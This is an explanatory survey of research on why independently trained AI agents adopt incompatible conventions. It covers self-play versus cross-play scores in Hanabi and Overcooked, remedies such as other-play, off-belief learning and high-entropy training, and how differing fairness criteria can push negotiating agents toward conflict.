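# Coordination failure between independently trained AI agents as a source of conflict

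## When do two AI agents have incompatible conventions?

Independently trained AI agents come from separate training runs, often at different companies, and have never practised together. Two such agents can each work well with their usual partners and still fail when they meet, because each has learned habits that the other does not share. Researchers in game theory and multi-agent machine learning study this as a coordination problem. It also matters to people who study the risks of advanced AI, because many agents will act for owners whose interests only partly agree, and incompatible habits might lead to conflict as well as lost opportunities.

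*Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) describes the basic situation, in which two companies separately train systems to negotiate on their behalf, then deploy them into the same environment without first agreeing on how the systems should treat each other. Each company is a principal, the party for which an agent acts. A principal can also be a person or a state. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) tends to reserve the word "agent" for the more autonomous, self-sufficient and goal-directed systems, but acknowledges that the line between agents and other AI systems is not always clear.

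In this picture, a company chooses a policy, which is a rule that takes everything the agent has observed so far and returns an action, or a probability for each possible action. A policy can react to a partner because the agent's observations include the partner's past moves. But the company fixes the pattern of reactions in training, before it knows which partners its agent will meet.

Independently trained agents already encounter one another. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra et al., 2026) gives the examples of self-driving cars from Waymo, Tesla and Wayve, and of coding agents built on different companies' language models that work on the same program. In videos that Tesla released in October 2026, one of its robotaxis stops in its lane while a Waymo makes a wide right turn (Infobae, *En video*, 2026). The same month, a Waymo, a Zoox and a Tesla blocked one another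 on a narrow street in Austin, Texas. According to World Journal's *誰會讓路？*, the Zoox backed up until a parked car stopped it, while the Waymo kept creeping forward although it had room to pass. Nobody has established why, but one viewer guessed that the Waymo had mistaken the front of the Zoox for its rear. If so, the cause was a perception error rather than incompatible conventions.

### Driving on the left or the right

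Choosing which side of the road to drive on is a simple example of how incompatible conventions arise. Suppose a carmaker trains a driving agent in a simulator where every other car runs the same policy. The physics of the road favour neither side, but early in training the cars happen to drift slightly more to one side. The more common side is then safer, so training strengthens the habit until every car keeps to it. A second carmaker that trains its agent the same way has an even chance of ending up with the opposite convention.

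Each car gets 1 point if they pass each other safely and 0 if they crash. In this table and those that follow, each cell lists the row player's payoff first and the column player's second.

| | Keep left | Keep right |
|---|---|---|
| **Keep left** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Keep right** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

If both cars keep left, or both keep right, they are in equilibrium, meaning that neither car gains by changing its own policy alone. Each equilibrium is also a convention, a pattern of behaviour that works only because others follow it too, even though a different pattern could have worked.

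*ConventionPlay* (2026) makes that idea more formal by defining a convention as a set of policies, any two of which can cooperate successfully, just as any two French speakers can talk to each other. Two agents are compatible under this definition if at least one convention contains both of their policies. An adaptive agent can belong to several conventions at once, like a person who speaks both French and English. Some conventions can give everyone much higher rewards than others.

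Researchers detect incompatibility by comparing two scores. Self-play tests an agent with copies of itself or with the partners from its own training. Cross-play puts together agents from separate training runs or different developers. For two runs A and B of a two-player game, Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, define the cross-play score as

½ × [score(A as player 1, B as player 2) + score(B as player 1, A as player 2)],

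so that neither run profits from having the easier role. They then subtract the average cross-play score from the average self-play score. A large gap means that the agents lean on arbitrary conventions from training.

On the imaginary road, the self-play score is 1, because every agent does perfectly with itself. The expected cross-play score is ½, because half of all pairs crash. No actual pair scores ½, since any two agents either pass safely every time or crash every time. Wolski and colleagues likewise observe that cross-play scores tend to fall into separate clusters, so they warn against judging a training method from a handful of runs.

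The more conventions a task involves, the less likely two independently trained agents are to match. If a task allows k equally good conventions and each training run settles on one at random, two agents match with probability 1/k. If they must match on n separate two-way choices, the probability is (½)ⁿ. With three such choices, such as which side to keep to, who gives way in a narrow gap, and what flashing headlights mean, the probability is one in eight.

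A low cross-play score is not proof of incompatible conventions, because the agents may simply play badly, so researchers compare it with the self-play score. In most experiments, "independently trained" means that researchers ran the same code several times with different random seeds, the numbers that set a program's chance events. Agents trained this way are much less independent than agents from two rival companies. Wolski and colleagues tested whether this shortcut gives misleading results. They trained 176 agents with 22 variants of the code for the cooperative game Yokai, and kept the 11 variants whose agents played well among themselves. Agents from different variants averaged 4.85 points together, and agents from different runs of one variant averaged 4.89, a difference well within the margin of error. This suggests that coding details matter little, but the test covered only one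 game, and all the variants used the same coordination method, Other-Play, which discourages agents from making arbitrary choices between equivalent options. Agents from companies that never agreed on a method could differ by much more.

In the demanding form of the problem, called zero-shot coordination, agents must coordinate at their first meeting with no shared training and no prior agreement on how to act in the task. Hayler and colleagues point out that the standard formulation does let the developers agree beforehand on a general learning rule that makes no reference to the particular game. For example, developers could agree on "never build a habit on a choice between two equivalent options", but not on "drive on the left".

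On real roads, the law sets which side to drive on, so carmakers in one country follow the same convention. The problem returns when agents learn from different rules, as Hammond and colleagues found with language models trained on two countries' driving rules. Two agents have incompatible conventions only when three conditions hold together: more than one pattern of behaviour would work, nothing that both developers know and use singles one out, and the agents do not adjust in time once they meet.

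Incompatible conventions are not a problem in games of pure opposition, such as chess. When one player's gain is exactly the other's loss, an equilibrium policy guarantees a minimum payoff whatever the opponent does, so a developer can train a strong player without knowing whom it will face. Hammond and colleagues stress that this guarantee does not hold when the players can gain together.

### Three kinds of game

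The road example is a common-interest game, one in which all players want exactly the same outcomes. Teammates who win a prize together or not at all have a common interest, but two agents competing for a prize only one of them can win have opposed interests, even though both want the prize. Few pairs of people ever meet this standard. Hammond and colleagues expect common-interest games mostly where a single principal deploys several agents on one task. They accept cars of different makes as an approximate case, since the harm of a collision far outweighs the benefit of getting slightly ahead.

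Everything between common interest and pure opposition is a mixed-motive game, in which the players' interests partly overlap and partly conflict. The best known is the Prisoner's Dilemma:

| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Defect** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

A player scores 1 point more by defecting, whatever the other player does. If the game is played once, mutual defection is therefore the only equilibrium, and it leaves both players worse off than mutual cooperation. Cooperation can last if the game is repeated. Suppose each player cooperates until the other defects, and then defects forever. A player who defects gains 1 point now and loses 1 point in every later round, so cooperation holds as long as each player values the next round at least half as much as the present one.

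The temptation to defect makes the game hard, but the players have little reason to be unsure what cooperation would mean. Stastny and colleagues argue that because there is one obvious way to cooperate, principals who train their agents separately will find it relatively easy to choose matching policies. The repeated game does have other efficient equilibria. For example, two patient players could let one of them defect every tenth round without retaliation, for average payoffs of 2.1 and 1.8. But both principals would be unlikely to choose that arrangement, because plain mutual cooperation treats the players alike and yields the highest total.

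A bargaining problem has no such obvious answer. Let a buyer's agent and a supplier's agent each name one of two contracts, and let a sale go through only if they name the same one:

| | Contract A | Contract B |
|---|---|---|
| **Contract A** | 3, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **Contract B** | 0, 0 | 2, 3 |

The buyer (rows) does better under contract A, and the supplier does better under contract B. Stastny and colleagues use the same payoffs for Bach or Stravinsky, a game in which two people want to go to a concert together but prefer different composers. Agreement on either contract is an equilibrium, and it is also Pareto-optimal, which means that no other outcome makes one player better off without making the other worse off. This makes the game a bargaining problem, which Stastny and colleagues define as a game with several Pareto-optimal equilibria over which the principals have conflicting preferences.

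A carmaker that learned which side of the road the other carmaker had chosen would willingly retrain its agent to match. The supplier has a reason not to, because the two companies in its negotiation prefer different contracts. If each company pursues the seemingly sensible goal of training its agent to hold out for the contract it likes best, the agents never match, whereas random choice would let them match half the time.

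In this version of the game, the agents can choose a contract fairly by tossing a coin they can both see, for an expected 2.5 points each. But the coin toss is itself a convention, and it helps only if both developers thought of it and let their agents see the same coin. If they have no shared signal, each agent names its favourite contract three times in five in the equilibrium that treats them alike. They then match in 48 per cent of meetings and average 1.2 points each, less than either would get if they agreed on the contract it likes less. In an asymmetric variant, different standards of fairness favour different outcomes, so even the coin toss is no longer the obvious compromise.

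### Miscoordination, conflict and three degrees of harm

Hammond and colleagues distinguish two kinds of failure in these games, miscoordination and conflict. Miscoordination occurs when agents want the same outcome but act incompatibly, as when the left-hand driver meets the right-hand driver. Conflict is any outcome of a mixed-motive game that is not Pareto-optimal, which includes wars, lawsuits, overfishing and the race between governments to loosen their laws. They note that other writers often use the word more narrowly. Under their definition, a negotiation that ends with no contract counts as conflict even if both sides part on good terms. But if one agent cooperates in the Prisoner's Dilemma and the other defects, for payoffs of 0 and 3, the outcome is not a conflict, because any outcome that is better for the cooperator is worse for the defector.

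With so wide a definition, it takes no experiment to show that incompatible conventions can cause conflict. Any mismatch in the contract game is a conflict by definition. The claim becomes informative only with some account of how bad things get, and three degrees of harm serve for that:

| Degree of harm | What the agents do | In a dealing between buyer and supplier |
|---|---|---|
| Missed gain | Both go on acting as they would with a cooperative partner, but their actions do not fit together | They keep naming different contracts, and no sale takes place |
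| Return to non-cooperation | At least one agent stops cooperating and looks only to its own payoff | The supplier also ends the buyer's credit, and the buyer stops sharing its sales forecasts |
| Active damage | At least one agent acts to lower the other's payoff, even at a cost to itself | The supplier holds back parts that the buyer needs, and loses the income from them |

The last two usually involve a punishment policy, which an agent follows to make a partner worse off after judging that the partner has defected. Which of them occurs can depend on a single design decision. Stastny and colleagues modified an existing algorithm that punishes by switching to selfish play, so that it instead switches to a policy that minimises the opponent's reward. In one of their games, where agents collect coins on a grid, an agent with this policy may stand still and give up a coin of its own so that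 the other cannot collect any. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both kinds of punishment are the same move, because defecting is both the most profitable choice for an agent and the most harmful to the other player.

The degrees rank kinds of conduct, not the size of the loss. A head-on crash between two cars with different conventions may kill people, but it still counts as a missed gain, because each car was only driving as it would among cars that share its convention. A mismatch cannot lead an agent any further than that if the agent has no punishment policy and no selfish fallback. However, many agents in mixed-motive games will need a defence of this kind, because a partner could otherwise exploit them freely. Such a defence requires a rule for deciding when the partner has defected, and an agent that learned its rule among its own kind may mistake an unfamiliar convention for defection.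 The case for mismatch as a serious source of conflict depends on whether a mismatch alone can produce a return to non-cooperation or active damage between agents that would each have cooperated with a copy of itself and whose principals intend no harm.

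## Why does self-play teach habits that fail with unfamiliar partners?

Researchers usually train cooperative agents by reinforcement learning, in which a program plays a game many times and shifts its policy towards the actions that brought more reward. In self-play, the program controls all the players. With two players, training aims for the pair of policies with the highest average score. Several very different pairs often share that score, so chance events early in training determine which one the agents learn.

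*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the problem with a small game. Two strangers each choose one of ten levers without seeing the other's choice. They score 1 point if they both choose the same one of nine levers, 0.9 if they both choose the tenth, and nothing if their choices differ. They share no names for the levers, so they can't use labels such as "number 4" or "the one on the left" to coordinate.

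For each agent, a lever is worth its payoff multiplied by the probability that the partner also chooses it. If an agent starts training by choosing each lever one time in ten, each of the nine better levers is worth 0.10, and the odd lever 0.09. After some random trials, the agent might choose lever 4 slightly more often, with probability 0.11. Its partner is a copy, so it does the same. Lever 4 is now worth 0.11, and the others are worth a little less than before. Training then raises the probability of lever 4 further, which raises its value, until both copies choose it every time. Another run can settle on lever 7 instead.

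Both runs end with a perfect score, so neither designer sees any sign of trouble. But agents from two separate runs choose the same lever only one time in nine, for an average of 0.11 points, which is hardly better than choosing blindly. They could have scored 0.9 by both choosing the odd lever, the only one they could identify from the payoffs alone. Self-play steers agents away from that lever because it starts out worth less than the others and can never give a perfect score. Hu and colleagues repeated the training with 30 random seeds. The self-play agents scored 1 with their own partners and failed with everyone else's, whereas agents trained with an alternative method called other-play scored 0.9 with both.

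### Private codes in Hanabi

Larger games contain many such arbitrary choices. Since 2020 the main test of coordination between strangers has been Hanabi, a cooperative card game. The standard deck, as described by Hayler and colleagues, has 50 cards in five colours. Each colour has three 1s, two each of the 2s, 3s and 4s, and one 5. The players build one stack per colour in order from 1 to 5, for a maximum of 25 points. Each player sees the partner's cards but not their own. On each turn a player plays a card, discards one, or uses up a hint to point out all the partner's cards of one colour or one rank. The players lose one of their three lives when a card is played out of order, and the game ends when they have lost all three.

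Hints are scarce, so good players give them extra meaning. Two people might agree that a hint about the newest card means "play it now". Self-play agents develop their codes through the same feedback as in the lever game. If the receiver happens to play its second card slightly more often after a "blue" hint, the sender earns more by hinting blue when that card is safe to play. This makes playing the second card a better response to the hint. Hu and colleagues found an agent that named one particular colour to mean "discard your first card", while a partner from another training run took the same hint to mean "play your second card".

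Researchers trained 12 agents with a then-leading self-play method, using four network designs and three random seeds for each. The agents averaged 23.97 points with the partners they trained with and 2.52 when paired with one another. But the gap depended heavily on the training. When the researchers added a task in which each agent predicted whether its own cards were safe to play or discard, the average score between separately trained agents rose to 17.65, although the task did nothing directly to prevent private codes. The researchers think it encouraged agents to act on what hints literally reveal.

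Coordination with unfamiliar partners gets worse with more players. In *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs* (Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2025), two-player teams trained with a standard self-play algorithm scored 24.51 in self-play and 15.45 in cross-play. Four-player teams scored 24.59 in self-play but 0.31 in cross-play, where each player came from a different run.

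### Unfamiliar situations in Overcooked

Agents that play well among themselves may fail with strangers for reasons other than incompatible conventions. Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) point out in *OvercookedV2* that a good policy may fail in situations that did not occur in training.

The Button Game isolates the problem of unfamiliar situations. One player, Alice, sees either a cat or a dog and presses one of several buttons. Whichever button she presses, an odd-numbered light comes on for one pet and an even-numbered light for the other. Bob sees the light and guesses the pet. He doesn't need to agree on a code with Alice, because whether the light's number is odd or even always identifies the pet. Self-play agents still failed with partners from other training runs, because each Bob had seen only the few lights his own Alice used. A Bob trained with an Alice that pressed buttons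 at random scored perfectly with every partner.

The same weakness explains much of the gap between self-play and cross-play scores in Overcooked, a game in which two cooks prepare and deliver soup in a small kitchen. Gessler and colleagues trained ten agents by ordinary self-play, then another ten whose practice games started from varied situations recorded while all the agents played one another. The gap fell from 61 points to 8 in one kitchen, from 104 to 44 in another, and from 118 to 71 in a third. The researchers conclude that unfamiliar situations caused most of the gap. Their conclusion fits the first kitchen best, since most of the gap remained in the third. Rival companies would find this method hard to copy, because it requires recordings of the unfamiliar agents that an agent will later meet.

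To test conventions more directly, Gessler and colleagues built OvercookedV2, in which one cook knows something that the other needs. Each agent sees only part of the kitchen. There are several recipes, and a sign shows which one to cook, but often only one agent can see it. A wrong delivery can cost points, so scores can fall below zero. The new kitchens come in three types:

- In Grounded Coordination, the agent that sees the sign can pay to press a button that shows its partner the recipe.
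- In Test-Time Protocol Formation, there is no such button, but both agents learn whether a delivery was correct and can adjust.
- In Demo Cook, an agent can convey the recipe only through its actions, for instance by putting the first ingredient in the pot.

The button kitchens extend an earlier toy problem, the cat-dog game. Alice sees a pet, and Bob can guess whether it is a cat or a dog. A correct guess earns the team 10 points, and a wrong one loses 10. Before Bob guesses, Alice can switch a light on or off without penalty, show him the pet for a 3-point penalty, or end the game for 1 point. Bob can also end the game for 1 point instead of guessing. Self-play pairs use the light as a code and score 10. But if two training runs settle on opposite codes, a pair with one agent from each scores −10. Strangers do best if Alice shows Bob the pet, which scores 7.

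These are the average scores of ten agents in the simpler kitchen of each type, first with their own partners and then with strangers:

| Kitchen | Self-play agents: own partner | Self-play agents: strangers | Varied starts: own partner | Varied starts: strangers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounded Coordination | 154 | −55 | 156 | −17 |
| Test-Time Protocol Formation | 145 | −81 | 161 | −55 |
| Demo Cook | 172 | 36 | 170 | 112 |

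Varied starts helped a lot in Demo Cook, but they left a gap of over 170 points in the Grounded Coordination kitchen and over 200 in the Test-Time kitchen. Recordings of the games show self-play agents using private signals, such as placing a particular ingredient on the middle counter. When paired with a stranger, some agents stalled completely, and others repeatedly delivered the wrong dish. The evidence for incompatible conventions is much stronger here than in the original Overcooked, because the agents had to communicate and each pair had invented its own signals.

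### Learning rules that designers can share

In zero-shot coordination, designers may still agree on a general learning rule, which takes any game and returns policies for its players. Hu and colleagues asked which rule the designers should choose.

Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021) formalize this problem in *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination*. In their version, each designer separately trains a whole team with the same training rule, then keeps only one of its agents. The kept agents play a single game together. The best rule has the highest expected score in that game when the designers share no names for its states, observations or actions.

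**Other-play** removes habits that depend on such names. It uses the symmetries of a game, which are relabellings that leave its rules and rewards unchanged. In the lever game, any reshuffling of the nine equal levers is a symmetry. In Hanabi, so is any exchange of colours, which makes 120 symmetries in all. Other-play maximises

the average of J(π₁, φ(π₂)) over all symmetries φ,

so each agent must do well with a partner whose version of the game has random labels. In practice, the training program recolours the Hanabi cards separately for each player before every game. A code such as "blue means play your second card" then fails most of the time and dies out. In the lever game, a partner's favourite among the nine equal levers lands in a random place, but the odd lever stays put, so agents learn to choose it.

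Other-play raised the cross-play score of the 2020 Hanabi agents from 2.52 to 15.32, or to 22.07 when combined with the card-prediction task. It did not remove codes that treat all colours alike. For example, one agent used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card", and swapping the colours does not change that code.

Treutlein and colleagues found a more basic fault in other-play. Hu and colleagues had argued that it is the best rule two designers could adopt, but their proof assumed that it leads to a single best policy. For example, in a game with two levers and two rounds, two players score a point each time they pick the same lever, and they see each other's first choice before the second round. If they match in round one, they can both repeat their choice or both switch, and either plan guarantees another match. No relabelling of the levers turns "repeat" into "switch", so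 other-play gives designers no basis for choosing between them. Treutlein and colleagues proved that designers can solve the formal problem by adding a shared rule for breaking ties. But that rule is itself an arbitrary convention, which the field had set out to avoid. They therefore proposed a stricter version of the problem, in which designers may share high-level ideas but no code, parameters or random seeds.

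Another limitation of other-play is that someone must list the symmetries in advance. *Expected Return Symmetries* (Muglich, Forkel and colleagues, 2025) presents a way for agents to discover suitable relabellings instead. Each designer first trains several self-play teams and freezes their policies. A second program then searches for ways to relabel actions and observations so that the frozen teams still score well. These relabellings need not preserve the rules of the game, so they cover more kinds of convention than ordinary symmetries. Finally, the designer trains new agents by other-play, using the relabellings that best preserved the score. In Hanabi, 11 learned relabellings gave a cross-play score of 21.64, against 8.61 for other-play with all 120 colour exchanges and 4.02 for plain self-play.

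**Off-belief learning** changes how an agent interprets its partner's past moves. According to *The Convention Gap* (2026), the agent treats those moves as though a fixed policy had made them, while assuming that future play will follow the policy it is learning. If the fixed policy acts at random, a hint that two cards are blue tells the agent only that the cards are blue, not why its partner gave the hint. Agents cannot develop a private code this way, because the receiver would not infer anything beyond the hint's literal meaning. Later levels of training let agents infer more from past actions, according to *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions* (2026). Since every run builds on the same literal reading, separate runs tend to arrive at the same inferences.

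In three-player Hanabi, *Off-Belief Learning* (2021) reported scores of 20.52 in self-play and 20.41 in cross-play at the first level, rising to 22.71 and 22.50 at the second. Other-play reached 23.98 in self-play but only 17.36 in cross-play. At these early levels, off-belief agents scored somewhat lower than other-play agents with their own partners but much higher with unfamiliar ones.

**Training with varied partners** exposes one agent to many conventions. In the simplest form, the agent maximises the sum of its scores with N partners, Σ J(π, πᵢ). *Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Evolving Games* (2025) compares six versions, which differ in whether the agent also practises with itself and in which players the partners learn to play well with. *ConventionPlay* adds a step that identifies the partners' conventions from their cross-play scores with one another.

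Training an agent with a group of self-play partners works poorly in the lever game. Each partner pulls one of the nine equal levers, so pulling the odd lever never earns anything in training. As Treutlein and colleagues point out, the best response to such a group is to choose at random among the nine. Varied partners help more in long games, where an agent has time to recognise a convention and follow it. But when Hu and colleagues tried population training in Hanabi, the resulting agents did not score well with unfamiliar partners.

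**High-entropy training** makes self-play less sensitive to chance. Entropy measures how evenly an agent spreads its choices, and many training programs add a small reward for it, weighted by a coefficient α. Take a game with two equal levers where a match pays 1 point. If both copies choose the first lever with probability p, training settles where

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(2p − 1)/α)).

If α is at least ½, the only solution is p = ½, so an accidental preference for one lever fades. If α is 0.4, there are also stable solutions at about 0.86 and 0.14. An accidental preference then grows, so separate runs can end up favoring different levers.

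Forkel and colleagues proved that every cooperative game of the usual formal type has such a threshold. Above it, all training runs lead to the same policy, which treats equivalent options alike. Their proof covers only idealised training with exact, infinitely small steps. They withdrew an earlier claim about ordinary, noisy training after finding a mistake in its proof, though they still believe the claim is true.

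Entropy makes agents play somewhat randomly, so after training the researchers had them always take their most probable action. In two-player Hanabi, raising α from 0.01 to 0.05 increased the cross-play score from 15.45 to 24.45 and lowered the self-play score by only 0.03. With four players, the cross-play score rose from 0.31 to 24.10. Five-player games needed a higher α of 0.08, and the cross-play score was still about two points below the self-play score. A different network design nearly closed that gap.

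The progress in two-player Hanabi looks like this:

| Training method | Experiment | Self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | Hu and colleagues, 2020 | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Other-play | Hu and colleagues, 2020 | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| Other-play with card prediction | Hu and colleagues, 2020 | 24.06 | 22.07 |
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | *Off-Belief Learning*, 2021 | 24.10 | 23.76 |
| Expected return symmetries | Muglich and colleagues, 2025 | 23.74 | 21.64 |
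| Off-belief learning, level 6 | Forkel and colleagues, 2025 | 24.35 | 24.30 |
| High-entropy self-play | Forkel and colleagues, 2025 | 24.48 | 24.45 |

The experiments used different networks and base algorithms, so small differences between rows mean little. But by 2025, an ordinary self-play algorithm with one unusual setting had almost closed the gap in two-player Hanabi. Self-play therefore does not always produce incompatible conventions.

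### How far do the solutions extend?

The methods have worked less well outside Hanabi. In the Grounded Coordination kitchen, Gessler and colleagues found that other-play raised the average score with strangers from −55 to 4. Training with a population of self-play agents and their earlier versions raised it to 46, still well below the 154 that self-play agents scored with their own partners. In the Test-Time kitchen, neither method averaged more than 6 points with strangers. Gessler and colleagues expect off-belief learning to struggle there too, because the agents cannot show each other the recipe and must invent signals as they play.

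A smaller gap between self-play and cross-play scores can also give a false impression of success. When Muglich and colleagues applied expected return symmetries to the Grounded Coordination kitchen, the gap shrank from about 156 points to 12, mostly because agents played worse with their own partners. The self-play score fell from 162 to 28, while the cross-play score rose only from 6.7 to 15.8.

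High-entropy training can also fail. In Yokai, the cooperative game in which Wolski and colleagues tested other-play, the gap closed only when α was so high that agents could no longer learn to play effectively. In the cat-dog game, the method works when the penalty for showing the pet is 3 points but fails when it is 8. Strangers could still earn 2 points by showing the pet, compared with 1 for ending the game. But during high-entropy training Bob often guesses at random even after he has seen the pet, so Alice learns not to show it.

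Forkel and colleagues also describe a game in which matching on either of two equivalent options pays 3 and matching on a third option pays 2. High-entropy agents favour the two equivalent options and average 1.5, although they would be guaranteed 2 if both chose the third. By the same reasoning, they would choose among the nine equal levers in Hu and colleagues' game and match one time in nine, so the most successful method in Hanabi fails in the simple game that other-play solves. Off-belief learning also has trouble in a game with three levers and two rounds. Players who fail to match in the first round can both move to the lever that neither has tried, but off-belief agents do not learn to do this because they treat the first choices as random.

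This matters for independent developers because a method works best when both sides use it. In the lever game, an other-play agent always chooses the odd lever, and a self-play agent never does. Their average scores depend on the methods that the two developers choose:

| | Self-play | Other-play |
|---|---|---|
| **Self-play** | 0.11, 0.11 | 0, 0 |
| **Other-play** | 0, 0 | 0.9, 0.9 |

If one developer uses self-play, the other gains nothing by adopting other-play. Choosing a training method is therefore also a coordination problem. It is easier than choosing a lever, since both developers prefer the same solution. It gets harder when they must choose one method for many games, because different methods succeed in different games.

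Most experiments, including the Yokai test by Wolski and colleagues, avoid the difficulty of coordinating across training methods by pairing agents that all learned by the same method. In Hanabi, Forkel and colleagues found that agents with different entropy settings coordinated almost perfectly if both settings were high and close together. Developers therefore have some room to vary how they train agents, but only within limits.

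People are a harder test because they learned to play in a completely different way. Hu and colleagues asked 20 members of a board game club to play Hanabi with two agents, without telling them how either worked. The self-play agent had averaged 20.99 with agents trained by the same method from different random seeds, but it averaged only 9.15 with people, and 85 per cent of those games ended with all three lives lost. The other-play agent averaged 15.75 with people and lost all its lives in 45 per cent of games. In 20 comparisons using the same deck, it did better than the self-play agent in 15, worse in three, and tied in two. Other-play clearly helped with human partners, but the self-play agent's result also shows that a high score with agents trained by the same method is a poor guide to how an agent will do with a very different partner.

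All these games are common-interest, which limits what they can show about conflict. A stalled cook or a misread hint is a missed gain, the mildest of the three degrees of harm. The agents had no reason to retaliate, since anything that lowered a partner's score lowered their own by the same amount. The remedies also rely on developers not caring which convention they end up with. Other-play can train both sides to avoid the nine equal levers because neither side has a favourite among them, but in a bargaining problem such as the contract game, each side has a favourite outcome.

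## What happens when agents prefer different ways of cooperating?

Agents can clash in a bargaining problem even if neither principal trains its agent to hold out for its favourite outcome. Both principals may mean to be fair, but there is more than one reasonable idea of fairness. Stastny and colleagues illustrate this with a lopsided version of Bach or Stravinsky, in which two players again want to attend a concert together:

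| | Bach | Stravinsky |
|---|---|---|
| **Bach** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Stravinsky** | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

In the game Bach or Stravinsky, two players each choose which concert to attend. The row player prefers Bach, and the column player prefers Stravinsky, but a player who goes to a different concert from its partner gets nothing. Neither player is therefore tempted to defect, as it would be in the Prisoner's Dilemma. If the two play many rounds and always choose the same concert, they only have to settle how often to hear each composer.

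A welfare function settles it by giving every joint outcome a single score. The utilitarian function adds up the two payoffs. The egalitarian function counts only the payoff of the worse-off player. The Nash product, named after the mathematician John Nash, multiplies what each player gains compared with a failure to agree, which here pays both players 0. If V₁ and V₂ are the players' average payoffs, the three functions score the main outcomes as follows:

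| Outcome | Payoffs | Utilitarian: V₁ + V₂ | Egalitarian: smaller of V₁ and V₂ | Nash product: V₁ × V₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always Bach | 4, 1 | **5** | 1 | 4 |
| Always Stravinsky | 2, 2 | 4 | **2** | 4 |
| Even alternation | 3, 1.5 | 4.5 | 1.5 | **4.5** |

Each function ranks a different outcome first. Alternating evenly also gives the highest Nash product of any mixture. If the players hear Bach in a share p of the rounds, the row player's payoff is 2 + 2p and the column player's is 2 − p, and the product 4 + 2p − 2p² is highest when p is ½. A fourth function, the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, gives both players the same fraction of their highest possible payoff. It also selects even alternation, which gives the row player 3 of a possible 4 points and the column player 1.5 of a possible 2.

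Stastny and colleagues use the term "normative disagreement" for cases where principals train their agents separately on inconsistent welfare functions. This differs from greed. Suppose two players could agree on payoffs of (15, 10) or (1, 11). The column player gets slightly more from the second, but the total is lower, the worse-off player gets less and the product of the payoffs is smaller. No impartial welfare function, meaning one that gives the same score if the two players swap payoffs, would favour the second agreement. Welfare functions can therefore rule out some demands as unreasonable, but in the concert game they leave at least three outcomes that a fair-minded principal could defend.

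Principals can't easily settle the matter by choosing the best function, because each one lacks some attractive property. The Nash product and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution select the same outcome even if someone multiplies all of one player's points by ten, which helps when nobody knows whether a point is worth as much to one player as to the other. The utilitarian and egalitarian functions don't have this property. But when the available payoffs improve, the Nash product and the utilitarian function can select an outcome that leaves one player worse off than before.

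Two principals can adopt the same function and still aim at different outcomes. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) points out that a designer must specify what each agent gets if cooperation fails, but usually leaves this implicit. Suppose the row player has another offer, so that failing to agree gives it 1 point instead of 0. The Nash product is then highest when the agents choose Bach in three rounds out of four, for payoffs of 3.5 and 1.25. If only one designer knows about the other offer, their agents will aim for different schedules.

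### When a coin toss is a fair way out

A shared coin toss is a fair way to settle the contract game between the buyer and the supplier because the game is symmetric, meaning that every outcome has a counterpart in which the players trade places. The toss treats both players alike without lowering their total payoff, so Stastny and colleagues argue that it is optimal under every impartial welfare function.

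A coin toss in the asymmetric game gives the row player an expected payoff of 3 and the column player 1.5. A utilitarian can object that always choosing Bach would give the players half a point more in total, and an egalitarian can object that the column player would get 2 at the other concert. Both players still do better with the toss than by going to different concerts, but the toss is now another proposal they can disagree about.

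The objections depend on a point being worth the same to both players. If each of the row player's points is worth only half as much as one of the column player's, the payoffs at the two concerts become (2, 1) and (1, 2), and the game is symmetric. Alternating equally between the concerts then satisfies all the functions. So in the simplest example, the principals disagree about fairness only if they think they can compare their gains. The rescaling works only because 4 × 1 equals 2 × 2. With payoffs of (5, 1) and (2, 2), no change of units would make the players' positions alike.

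The training methods that helped in common-interest games are of little use here. *Modelling Opinion Dynamics at Scale with Deep MARL* (2026) extends other-play to agents with different rewards. Its agents guess between two equivalent options, and some earn a reward for conforming. Other-play randomly relabels the options in training, which stops those agents from all settling on the same first guess before they have any information. But payoffs already distinguish Bach from Stravinsky, so other-play can't relabel them to stop one training run from settling on Bach and another on Stravinsky.

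### Two ways to train a cooperative agent

Stastny and colleagues tested two learning methods that other researchers had designed to produce cooperation in games like the Prisoner's Dilemma.

The first, learning with opponent-learning awareness (LOLA), takes account of how the partner learns. An ordinary learner adjusts its policy to raise its own payoff, as if the partner's policy were fixed. A LOLA learner assumes that its partner is about to make such an adjustment, and looks for a policy that will pay well afterwards. If θ₁ and θ₂ are the numbers that define the two policies, it tries to increase

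V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + η∇V₂),

where ∇V₂ is the direction of change in θ₂ that raises the partner's payoff fastest, and η is the size of the partner's step. The partner's best direction depends on θ₁, so the learner can influence it. For example, an agent that repays cooperation with cooperation makes cooperating profitable for its partner, whose next step then goes that way. According to *Preference-based opponent shaping in differentiable games* (2024), LOLA agents in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma learned tit-for-tat, the policy of copying the partner's last move. Nobody gives a LOLA agent a welfare function. Whatever division of the gains it favours comes out of training.

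The second method, approximate Markov tit-for-tat, starts from an explicit goal. The original version trains a pair of cooperative policies to maximise the players' total payoff, but Stastny and colleagues let the designer choose any welfare function. The designer also trains a punishment policy. During play, the agent compares its partner's move with the one the cooperative policy would have made, and calculates how much the partner gained from the difference. If it judges that the partner has defected, it simulates the game to work out how long to punish.

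Detecting defection was error-prone even when agents didn't disagree about fairness. Long simulations gave such noisy estimates of the partner's gain that agents detected defections that had not happened. The researchers switched to comparing rewards directly to reduce these false alarms.

For their tit-for-tat agents, they chose the utilitarian function and an inequity-averse one, which subtracts a penalty for unequal rewards from the total:

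V₁ + V₂ − β × (the expected gap between the players' recent rewards).

With a large enough β, the best outcome in the concert game is (2, 2), the same as under the egalitarian function.
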